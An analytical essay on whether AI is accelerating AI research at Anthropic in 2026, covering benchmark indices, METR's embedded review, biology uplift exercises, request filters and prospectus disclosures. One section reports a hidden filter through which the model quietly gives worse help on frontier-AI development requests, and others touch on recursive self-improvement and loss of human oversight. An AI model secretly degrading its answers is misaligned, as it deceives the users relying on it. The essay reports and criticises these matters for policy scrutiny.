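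Anthropic did not publish the underlying formula, but one can get a rough idea of what these figures imply. Suppose that progress rises with productivity raised to some fixed power, *e*. If a 40-fold gain in productivity is needed to double progress, then:

40<sup>*e*</sup> = 2, so *e* = log 2 ÷ log 40 ≈ 0.19

4<sup>0.19</sup> ≈ 1.3

On this assumption, Anthropic was progressing about 1.3 times as fast as it would have without AI, while its engineers were merging eight times as much code as in 2024. The assumption may well be wrong. If AI starts to choose better experiments as well as code them faster, it could also save computing power, which would change the relationship. But the calculation shows why people looking at the same company could honestly report an eightfold, fourfold or 1.3-fold effect.

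### Problems the company has already solved

A test built from a company's own past work can include some of the judgement that predefined tasks leave out. Anthropic examined 129 moments in early 2026 when one of its researchers, working with Claude, had taken a wrong turn. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each model's suggestion with the researcher's actual next step. It rated Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64%.

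Anthropic selected moments when the researchers had made poor choices, so these figures do not show that Mythos Preview had better judgement than they did. In another 127 cases, where the researcher's next step had been good, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The improvement from one model to the next is more informative than either percentage.

Since 2025, OpenAI has tested its models on 20 problems from its own research and engineering, each of which had delayed a major project by at least a day. The model gets the code and records from the time and must explain what went wrong. GPT-5, released in August 2025, solved almost none of them.

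Anthropic's version, CoBench, appeared in its August 2026 Risk Report. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes it as a set of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved, each of which requires a model to find the root cause. Anthropic removed the problems that Mythos Preview could solve reliably. It thought that a model scoring 85% on the rest might fully substitute for its research staff. Such substitution is one of the two ways to reach Anthropic's threshold.

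| Model | CoBench score | Points below the 85% mark |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 54.8% | 30.2 |
| Mythos 5 | 50.3% | 34.7 |
| Model 2 (internal only) | 62.8% | 22.2 |

The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to August 15, 2026* (2026) noted that Model 2 had beaten Mythos 5 by 12.5 points and relayed the conclusion that AI progress would take off in 2027. A single gain is weak evidence for that conclusion. Mythos Preview is older than Mythos 5 but scored higher, only 8 points behind Model 2, so scores do not rise steadily with each model. The remaining problems may also be harder than the ones Model 2 solved.

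The 85% threshold is itself a judgement. Finding the cause of a known failure is a large part of research, but someone also has to notice failures and decide which projects are worth a month of computing power. A model could score above 85% and still be bad at those two tasks. One that scored 70% could still speed up research a great deal if people kept choosing the projects. CoBench is therefore better evidence about whether AI can replace researchers than about how fast research progresses.

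### A jump or a steeper slope

Combined benchmark scores are meant to measure the pace of progress. Anthropic adapted an index from the research organisation Epoch AI that puts hundreds of benchmarks and about 300 models on one scale. The method estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, so two models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks. Anthropic then fits one straight line to its best models up to some date and another to its best models after that date, and divides the second slope by the first.

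In April 2026 this ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where Anthropic put the break between the lines. Anthropic's threshold requires the rate of progress to double, and most of this range appears to meet it. But a single model well above the trend can make the second line steep even without a lasting increase in the rate of progress.

Suppose an index has been rising by 10 points a year, and a new model in July scores 5 points more than expected. The extra points may be a one-time gain from training a much larger model than usual, with progress then continuing at 10 points a year, or the rate of progress may have doubled to 20 points a year.

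| Date | Old trend | One-time jump in July | Slope doubles from January |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| July | 105 | 110 | 110 |
| Next January | 110 | 115 | 120 |
| Next July | 115 | 120 | 130 |

Under both explanations, the score in the first July is the same and the slope ratio for the latest half-year is 2. The scores differ by 5 points six months later and by 10 points after a year. Real scores are also uncertain. Anthropic estimated Opus 5's score at 162.1, with a range from 158.0 to 167.3, so a 5-point difference could easily be missed. Mythos Preview's score was even harder to estimate because few benchmarks were difficult enough for it.

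Commenters on *Claude Mythos System Card Preview* argued that a big increase in model size and training compute should be expected to put a model above the trend. That would be a one-time jump. But if AI helps a company find one large improvement in every generation, the jumps add up to a steeper slope, even though each one looks like a special case when it arrives.

Anthropic attributed the rise to particular advances by its human researchers. It interviewed the people involved, who had received little help from the weaker models available at the time. It also investigated early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself, and found that the contributions were real but smaller than they first seemed. The interviews are probably the best evidence on the cause, but Anthropic would not publish the details of the advances, so most readers can't verify its account.

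Anthropic also pointed out that any acceleration that went into Mythos Preview came from earlier models, and that Mythos Preview's own effect would show up in the index only when its successors were scored. The index therefore cannot be used to clear a new model, because by the time the scores show that a model has sped up research, the company will have used it for months.

In spring 2026, Todd concluded in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic might be driving the start of an acceleration but that it was "too early to tell". Results for the next models were inconclusive. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were on the old trend, while Mythos 5 and Opus 5 were above it. Opus 5 scored almost the same as Mythos 5, so Anthropic saw no sign of a further change in slope.

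### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's second Risk Report covered events up to mid-July and included Model 2, which is more capable than Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) noted that the company saw signs that its models were accelerating research. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic reported that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would have been without AI. Anthropic concluded that its models had not reached the threshold.

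SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2* (2026) reported that Anthropic was less confident in this conclusion than before. Anthropic's set tasks no longer ruled anything out, and a substantial number of engineers now thought that a model might replace junior staff within months. Model 2 was well ahead of Mythos 5 on CoBench but only 1.5 points ahead on the combined index, a gap that Mowshowitz put at about a month of progress. Mowshowitz guessed that Anthropic had built Model 2 for internal work and had not trained it in many of the general skills that benchmarks reward. If so, the index would understate how useful the model was for research.

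Anthropic explained that its main worry was a speedup much larger than a doubling. In the worst case, AI would speed up AI research so much that effective compute grew between a thousand and ten billion times in one year, compared with about 81 times in the policy's example of a doubled rate of progress. Anthropic therefore treats a doubling as an early warning. This is a good reason to act on uncertain evidence, because waiting until all the measures were consistent would use up the time the warning was meant to provide.

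The nearly straight line on Anthropic's graph seemed to imply that AI was barely changing the pace of progress. Mowshowitz found this hard to believe and suggested that progress might be getting harder at the same time. Testing that idea would require an estimate of how fast Anthropic would be moving without AI. The company has internal measures based on productivity estimates and how much of its research uses AI, but it publishes few of them for competitive reasons. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the report but had not done so by August.

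## Mid-2026: other sciences, and blocked requests for help with AI development

Anthropic's research threshold mentions energy, robotics and weapons development alongside AI, but Anthropic evaluates only AI research. A model can reach the threshold by replacing the company's own researchers or by doubling the pace of AI progress. Both conditions concern AI, so a model that tripled the pace of weapons research would not meet either.

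Anthropic thinks that AI research suits its models best and is easiest to assess. It also argues that a large enough acceleration in AI would soon bring on every other danger. The last argument applies only if AI research accelerates first, and ease of assessment does not show that other fields are safe. The claim that AI research suits models best matters more, because it lets Anthropic draw conclusions about fields it has not tested. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic inferred in February that the risk of its models automating any kind of research was very low, based on Claude Opus 4.6's limits as an entry-level AI researcher.

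That inference is reasonable for full automation, since most sciences involve physical experiments that a language model cannot do by itself. It is weaker for acceleration, because how much a model speeds up a field depends on what is slowing that field down. An AI laboratory may lack computing power, which a better model does not supply, while a biology team may lack someone who knows the literature on an obscure fungus. A model might supply that knowledge even if it is worse at biology than at programming.

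Biology offers a partial check, because Anthropic has separate thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and so tests its models' biology closely.

### Months of planning in 16 hours

In June 2026 Anthropic reported an exercise with Claude Mythos 5, then its most capable model. Six biologists with PhDs were each paired with an expert in using language models. Each pair had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from an imaginary engineered fungus resistant to a new class of treatments. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, and two of those were world-leading experts on the fungus or on resistance to it. The other three were general microbiologists.

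Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, with an average of 72.5. At eight hours a day, that average is 580 hours, so the teams worked about 36 times as fast in elapsed time.

The real figure could be very different. No team did the task without AI, so the comparison relies on the graders' guesses, and nobody tested the plans on actual plants. Six teams are also too few to establish that generalists do better. When Anthropic ran a similar exercise with Mythos 5.1 for its September system card, the specialists did slightly better, although the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs. Together, the exercises suggest that the model makes up for much of the knowledge generalists lack, at least in planning. Seven of the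 nine participants in the second exercise thought they could not have completed the task without it.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the June launch announcement, contains more evidence that AI was speeding up biology:

- The company's protein designers completed parts of the drug design process about ten times as fast, and nine of 14 protein targets yielded strong candidates for further work.
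- In blind comparisons, its scientists preferred Mythos 5's hypotheses in molecular biology to those of weaker Claude models about 80% of the time.
- In just over a week of mostly independent work, Mythos 5 gathered data on millions of cells from 138 animal species and trained a program to match cells that do the same job in different animals. The program outperformed one recently published in *Science*, though it was a hundredth of the size.

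All of these figures come from a company describing its own product, and they concern tasks that can be done on a computer. They also show that acceleration can be spread across many steps. In the drug design work, the model chose where a new protein should attach to its target, ran the design software and recovered when a run failed. Scientists do these things every day, and a reviewer would have no reason to stop any of them.

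Speeding up one stage of research speeds up the whole project much less, as with coding in an AI laboratory. If a drug takes ten years to develop, including one year of design, designing it ten times as fast saves only about 11 months. But much of the remaining time goes on clinical trials, which a weapons programme would skip, so the same help might speed up weapons development more than drug development.

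Anthropic concluded in June that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its research staff and had not doubled the pace of AI progress. But it thought the model might now be able to replace world-class human experts in a few areas of biology. A model's ability to do AI research therefore looks like a doubtful proxy for its ability in other fields, since it may begin to replace leading specialists in those fields while it is still far from replacing Anthropic's researchers.

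### The reworded novel-weapons threshold

Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons two weeks before it released Mythos 5. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the company's categories, gives the earlier wording. A model reached the threshold if it could "significantly help" dangerous groups, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, make and use weapons far more destructive than COVID-19.

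Since 26 May, a model has had to "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts whose absence is the main obstacle to developing such weapons. The well-funded team Anthropic has in mind would have millions of dollars and some recent PhD graduates from top programmes.

This change made the threshold harder to reach by excluding help that falls short of replacing an expert, however useful that help is. But the weapon now has to be only about as destructive as COVID-19 rather than far more destructive, which makes the threshold easier to reach.

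Anthropic explained only that the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern". A good argument for the change is that almost any capable research tool significantly helps an expert team, so evaluators had little to look for under the old test. Whether a model can replace an expert is easier to study, because evaluators can give generalists the model and see whether they match specialists, as Anthropic did in the rice exercise.

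Mowshowitz accepted that replacing scarce experts was a reasonable main scenario but worried about ignoring other routes to a weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* points out a consequence of the change: by August, Anthropic acknowledged that its models might give significant help to the relevant groups but said they did not meet the new threshold.

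The Mythos 5 case supports this objection. Anthropic thought the model could probably speed up expert teams developing new biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success". That is hard to distinguish from significant help. Whether the model would have crossed the old threshold also depends on how destructive the resulting weapons could be, so the rewording did not necessarily change the outcome.

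The new wording also leaves a gap between Anthropic's thresholds. A model could double the speed of leading specialists already working in a state weapons programme without reaching either threshold. It would not reach the novel-weapons threshold because it replaces none of the specialists, and it would not reach the general research threshold because that threshold's conditions concern only AI.

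### What short biology tests can miss

For its September system card, Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on several short biology tasks. In one, the model had two hours to analyse measurements of RNA sequences and design better sequences. It scored above the 90th percentile of 57 human participants at predicting how well sequences would work.

Anthropic nevertheless judged that the model did not reach the novel-weapons threshold, mainly because of weaknesses that experts noticed while working with it. Mythos 5.1 rarely produced original ideas and tended to accept the user's framing. It almost never invented citations but sometimes misstated the cited papers' findings. It also produced laboratory plans that ignored limits on space or staff.

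The company admitted that its automated tests were "necessarily bounded" and might miss general improvements that make biological research more productive. This seriously limits their use for detecting acceleration. A new model might score the same as the last one at designing RNA but save a scientist two hours a day on reading, planning and analysis, which over a year could matter more than a higher score.

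If the tests cannot settle the matter, the decision depends on a small number of experts. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably fell short of the threshold. But it noted that some of the evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, and that Anthropic had not disclosed any independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks. Only three experts rated the model's help with chemical weapons. Two compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third rated it 0 on a scale from 0 to 4. With so few ratings, replacing one expert could noticeably change the result.

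*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the system card, argues that the company's checks for novel weapons and for automated research have both shifted from formal tests to "largely vibe checks". That is a little harsh on the rice exercise, which used independent graders and compared specialists with generalists. But the commentary is right that this approach depends on evaluators who are not looking for a reason to proceed.

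### Filtering requests below the threshold

Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 even though it thought the model was below both thresholds. It released the model to the public on 9 June as Claude Fable 5, with classifiers that checked for requests in four areas. A small group of approved organisations got Mythos 5, the same model with some of those restrictions lifted.

A capability threshold applies to a whole model, and crossing it can oblige the company to change its security, its internal monitoring or its plans for the next model. Because a request filter applies to one request and affects only the person who sent it, the company can use one before a model reaches any threshold, adjust it within days, and exempt people it trusts.

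| Type of request | Response at launch | Access for approved users announced at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | A weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered, and the user was told | Yes |
| Biology and chemistry | The same, for most requests | Planned |
| Distillation (using Claude's answers to train a competing model) | The same | No |
| Frontier language-model development | Fable 5 answered less effectively, and the user was not told | No |

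### The hidden limits on AI development

The last row caused an argument within hours. Anthropic had described the hidden limits in a 319-page system card, and Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quoted the passage. The limits covered requests for help with developing frontier language models. Anthropic gave three examples:

- pretraining pipelines, the systems that feed a new model the bulk of its training data;
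- distributed training infrastructure, which spreads training across many computers;
- the design of chips for machine learning.

When Fable 5 received such a request, Anthropic could alter the prompt, adjust the model's internal activity or make small changes to its parameters to make its help less useful. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

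Anthropic was worried about speeding up other developers, who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. It had raised this concern in its February Risk Report and still said it was unsure how serious the risk was. Its terms of service already forbade using Claude to develop competing models, but Anthropic argued that a technical limit would also stop the people most willing to break those terms.

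Willison found the talk of self-improving AI "pretty science-fiction" and disliked the idea of a model silently corrupting its answers to slow research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* made a fuller case against the policy. Its author, who builds open AI models, accepted Anthropic's right to restrict its product and thought the visible filters were consistent, if frustrating, but called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying the user "categorically misaligned". The essay also argued that the policy would protect Anthropic's lead and harm researchers outside the biggest companies, whose work helps society understand AI. It asked why Anthropic had not passed these requests to a weaker model, as it did with biology requests.

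On 11 June, two days after the release, Anthropic changed how it handles the blocked requests. In its apps, the latest Opus model now answers them, and the user sees which model replied. Software developers who connect to Claude directly get a refusal with a reason and can choose to have another model take over. On 12 June, Anthropic suspended all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of an unrelated US export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic later restored access.

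Hiding a filter has the practical advantage of making it harder to evade. If users can see when it triggers, someone trying to get around it can keep rephrasing a request until one version gets through. A visible filter may therefore have to be broader and block more harmless work.

The critics still had the better argument. A researcher who gets bad advice about training code needs to know whether the model made a mistake or the company weakened it on purpose. Because the filter was hidden, nobody working on machine learning could be sure, including the great majority whose requests it never affected. The policy was also awkward for Anthropic's safety work. The same system card assesses the risk that a misaligned Claude might undermine research at other AI companies, while Anthropic was deliberately and secretly making Claude less useful to those companies.

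The complaint about protecting Anthropic's lead applies to the visible version too. Anthropic would have a commercial reason to keep competitors from using its best model even if there were no danger. Its safety reason would be more believable if it offered exemptions to developers whose safeguards matched its own, but the launch announcement promised special access only for cybersecurity and biology.

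The filter also could not slow the acceleration that Anthropic's threshold covers, because that acceleration would come from inside the company, where staff were already using Mythos 5 extensively for their own research. At most, the filter could stop the model from having the same effect outside it.

### Biology filters and approved researchers

The biology filter affected many more people. Anthropic had long blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but in June it no longer thought this was enough. It was now concerned about well-funded groups as well as amateurs, and its models had become better at real scientific work. One test involved predicting whether modified viral shells would assemble correctly. That skill is useful for gene therapy, but it could also be used to design a dangerous virus.

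Fable 5 therefore passed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. In a commentary also called *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz criticised the range of affected questions as "sometimes comically" broad. Anthropic reported that all its filters together triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but this average includes sessions spent on unrelated work, such as writing code or summarising contracts. The share could have been close to 100% for a working biologist.

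Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) acknowledged that the company had intentionally blocked almost all biology questions at launch. It said the alternative was to delay the model for everyone by weeks or months. It also explained why a more precise filter was hard to build. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom. An attacker can also describe a dangerous project in the same terms as an ordinary one.

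Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts and retrained it. In tests, this cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. People could now ask Fable 5 about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology, and doctors could get more help with clinical questions.

The improvement mostly helped people who were not doing research. Fable 5 still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, and Anthropic admitted that the new model "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". If 1,000 requests triggered the old filter and 150 trigger the new one, those 150 may include nearly all the requests from professional scientists. A drop in blocked requests is therefore a poor measure of how much research the filter still delays.

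Anthropic accommodates these scientists by checking who they are. At launch, it planned to give a small number of researchers from various life-science organisations a version of the model without the biology and chemistry filters but with the cybersecurity filters. It later opened the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives approved professionals access to several Claude models with looser biology restrictions. By September, approved individuals and organisations could use Mythos 5.1 this way.

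Checking users is a sensible way to reduce misuse, because a person's employer and purpose provide information that cannot be learned from the wording of a request, but it does not limit how fast research goes. The approved laboratories are the ones best able to use the model, so if AI greatly accelerates biology, it will probably do so there first. Anthropic could use the programme to test whether this is happening. If it cannot admit every suitable laboratory at once, it could choose the order at random and compare how many projects the early and late entrants complete. This would take months, but it would measure the general productivity gain that the company's short tests may miss.

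## October to December 2026: Anthropic reports that its threshold has been met

In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. By 10 November it had told investors that it had met its research threshold. METR worked inside the company for most of the time between those statements and published its findings on 5 November.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

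METR's staff were at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and did the work of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and saw internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR calling this access "unprecedented". The access included scores for unreleased models and Anthropic's forecasts for a future one.

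Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety. The check could have helped explain the acceleration, because moving computing power from safety to capabilities might speed up progress without any help from AI.

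METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions.

Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow research down. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and state whether a finding depended on the redacted material. METR had earlier asked for agreements without vetoes,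 but the November assessment shows that a company can also withhold a great deal through redaction.

### An estimate of 1.9

The main published figure comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score that the company had also used in April. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the rate of the previous 19 months (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which is equivalent to almost two years of progress at the earlier rate in one year.

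Other ways of analysing the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested this could be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR still thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but said it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

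AP (2026) reported the result as Anthropic developing its AI "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier. METR's narrower conclusion covered only well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a clear way to judge the answer. Anthropic's threshold refers to overall capabilities. The company's models have been weaker at vague, week-long projects than at tidy problems, so they could be improving twice as fast on benchmarks but more slowly at the work researchers find hardest to hand over.

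The estimate depends heavily on unreleased models. Mowshowitz points out that the public models' scores alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview, after which progress continued at its old rate. Someone who tracked only released models could therefore have reasonably concluded that the rate of progress had not lastingly changed. The scores of newer internal models make that explanation hard to defend, and they raised the estimate from about 1.7 in an earlier system card for a Haiku model to about 1.9.

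### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI, so outsiders cannot check how METR reached its estimate.

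The two figures can be combined. If the earlier rate of progress is 1, the current rate is 1.9, and the acceleration is the difference:

1.9 − 1 = 0.9

AI's part of the acceleration = 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

Adding only AI's share of the increase to the old rate gives about 1.7 times that rate, so a rule that required AI by itself to double the rate of progress would not apply. A rule that required progress to double, with AI responsible for a substantial part of the increase, would come much closer to applying. AI's 80% share is clearly substantial, so the outcome would depend only on whether 1.9 is close enough to 2.

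Anthropic's rule resembles the second of these, but it also requires progress to be double the rate that the company would expect now without significant help from AI. On METR's figures, the other factors would have raised progress to about 1.18 times the old rate by themselves. The current rate is only 1.6 times that:

1.9 ÷ 1.18 ≈ 1.6

If AI's share of the speedup stayed at 80%, progress would have to reach about 2.7 times the earlier rate to be double what Anthropic could have managed without AI. The other factors alone would then have raised the rate to about 1.33 times the earlier one, and twice 1.33 is about 2.7.

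| What the rule requires | METR's central figure | Is it met? |
|---|---|---|
| Progress is double the earlier rate, and AI explains a substantial part of the increase | 1.9 | Just short |
| AI alone doubles the earlier rate | 1.7 | No |
| Progress is double what it would be now without AI | 1.6 | No |
| Progress is double the earlier rate when the index includes all developers' models | 1.4 | No |
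| Nobody can rule out that progress is double the earlier rate | 1.5 to 2.8 | Yes |
| The company expects progress to double | Redacted forecasts | Only the company can tell |

All of these answers are uncertain. At 2.8, the top of METR's interval, and with the same 80% share, the first three requirements would all be met, but at 1.5 none of them would be.

The earlier rate is also an imperfect baseline. Under Anthropic's policy, the baseline should be the fastest sustained progress made without significant help from AI, but some of the company's staff were already using AI to write code by October 2025. If that help sped up progress in the earlier period, the true acceleration is larger than 1.9. METR also listed the possibility that progress in the earlier period was unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look like an acceleration.

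### How much faster researchers would have to work

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, tried to infer what a doubling would mean for Anthropic's staff. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that algorithms would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress, close to the threefold figure that follows from Anthropic's example. Because the size of the acceleration and AI's share are uncertain, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

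In Cotra's simple model, researchers' labour and the computing power for experiments matter equally, so labour has to increase by the square of the gain in algorithms:

2² = 4 and 3² = 9

Researchers would therefore have to do four to nine times as much work to start a doubling. Sustaining it would take more, because a faster laboratory uses up the easier ideas sooner. Cotra estimates, with wide uncertainty, that the company now needs a tenfold gain, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12-fold.

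This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR's 2025 trial showed how wrong such impressions can be. How much extra labour speeds up progress is also uncertain. In Cotra's model, a 12-fold gain makes algorithms improve about 3.5 times as fast. If algorithms provide half of normal progress, as in the policy's example, overall progress becomes about 2.2 times as fast. Under the rough formula that fits Anthropic's figures from April, the same gain makes progress only about 1.6 times as fast, so the same staff estimate can put the company on either side of its threshold.

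Cotra expects the acceleration to compound, since better models would speed up the work on their successors. This matters for the last clause of Anthropic's threshold, which requires that continuing the trend seem likely to bring even greater acceleration. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent this over the next year. But METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, although researchers described "signs of life".

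### What the private August report said

In its other November document, METR reviewed the August Risk Report, which covered Anthropic's models up to 15 July. In the public version of the report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less confident private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

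METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied an acceleration of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The criticism is fair, because nobody could have measured the difference between Anthropic's estimate and its threshold. On an index that used to rise by 10 points a year, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is 0.3 points a year, while the plausible range for a single model's score was more than 9 points wide.

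The 1.97 comes from a leading indicator available in the summer, and the 1.9 comes from benchmark scores up to October. Because they are measured differently, the difference between them does not show a slowdown.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold, but that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. So the two organisations disagreed less about the state of Anthropic's research than about how to describe it. The 2025 policy's burden of proof would have made it hard to dismiss a crossing that METR found plausible, whereas the policy in force since February treats the threshold as unmet when the result is inconclusive.

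Cotra went further, writing on 6 November that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. The rule, as Cotra summarises it, depends on how progress compares with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and on whether automation could plausibly explain the increase. If one rounds up, METR's "about twice" and its 80% satisfy that version. But the summary omits the comparison with how fast Anthropic would be moving now without AI, and METR's central figures fall furthest short on that comparison.

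### The stock-market filings

Anthropic announced its own conclusion in a prospectus for investors, which it had to publish because it was preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time. The prospectus had to describe the risks to its business. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, estimated a price of $70 to $78 a share, which would raise between $56 billion and $63 billion before costs.

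Zinner compared the first three versions of the passage about research acceleration. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened. On 2 November it added that it had "in the past not identified" one until afterwards, and that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. On 10 November it said it had determined that the threshold was met. It also deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

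| Date | Who judged | What was judged | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic, in its public Risk Report | Models up to mid-July | Threshold not met |
| 2 November | Anthropic, in its amended prospectus | The company's progress | Might be met imminently |
| 5 November | METR | Models up to mid-July | Plausibly crossed |
| 6 November | Cotra | Progress up to October | Apparently crossed |
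| 9 November | Anthropic, in a system card | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Not met, but uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic, in its amended prospectus | Expected progress | Met |

Investors can sue a company if its prospectus leaves out an important risk, but a safety policy has no comparable penalty. That may be why the determination first appeared in a filing. As of 12 November, Zinner could find no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

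Anthropic also had a commercial reason to declare the threshold met. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the first version of the prospectus as making recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan and warning that Anthropic would lose to its rivals without it. An investor persuaded by that plan would welcome a doubling in the pace of research. The declaration was also easier to make because the policy in force required much less of the company at this point than its 2025 policy had.

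### One day apart

The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, said that Anthropic did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The model did not seem close to replacing all of the company's research staff. A day later, the prospectus said the threshold had been met, based on "what we expect from future models" and the company's overall rate of progress.

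A company can truthfully say that it has met the threshold and that its current model has not, because the policy lets Anthropic "observe or expect" a doubling. Suppose a company's index used to rise by 10 points a year, now rises by 19, and would rise by 12 without AI. To meet the threshold, it needs 24 points a year, which is double 12 and more than double 10. The observed rise of 19 is too small. But if the company is training a much better model and expects the index to rise by 26 points next year, it has met the threshold by expectation.

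This explanation is weaker if Mythos 5.2 is helping to build the future models. Benchmark scores lag behind research, so the scores available at a model's release will never show a doubling that the model itself causes. If Anthropic expected progress to double partly because of Mythos 5.2's work, it could have said so in the system card. The threshold describes the pace of a whole company, so it is awkward to apply to a single model.

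Acting on a forecast is reasonable, but outsiders can test it only if they know what it predicts. In the filing, Anthropic does not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR saw forecasts for future models, but Anthropic redacted them. If progress slows in 2027, outsiders will not be able to tell whether Anthropic's forecast was wrong or was about a later year.

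### What the determination obliged Anthropic to do

In the filing, Anthropic said that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications" of its determination, and that more reports would follow. Its policy already set out a plan for this point, including central records of AI development, security research and tests of its models' goals. The company also aims to become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the participants in its bug-bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report such flaws.

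These steps respond to a danger that Anthropic described to investors. As AI does more of the work, the company "may lose visibility across certain processes" until no person or group can readily understand or control them. Better records help as long as someone can still understand them, but they don't slow the research.

The policy requires a delay only in two situations, which depend on how advanced and how careful competitors are. Outside those situations, Anthropic can choose to postpone a training run, or to wait a fixed number of days before using a new model to help build the next one, but it could shorten or drop either delay without breaking its policy.

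Brinsa recalls that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down. But Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that Anthropic would not slow down by itself, although it would accept outside evaluators working inside the company. Both positions are consistent with the company's argument in February against pausing alone. Meeting the threshold therefore changed what Anthropic monitors and reports much more than how fast it works.

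The determination should strengthen outside review, which the policy promises for Risk Reports at this stage. The METR assessment suggests that such review will be useful but limited. METR learned enough to contradict Anthropic's public account of the summer, but readers still could not check the main conclusion. Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the study and accepted that it required redactions, but wanted Congress to subpoena the full report, as the journalist Kelsey Piper had first suggested. A subpoena would avoid the commercial objection to publication, since members of Congress could read the evidence without releasing it to Anthropic's competitors.

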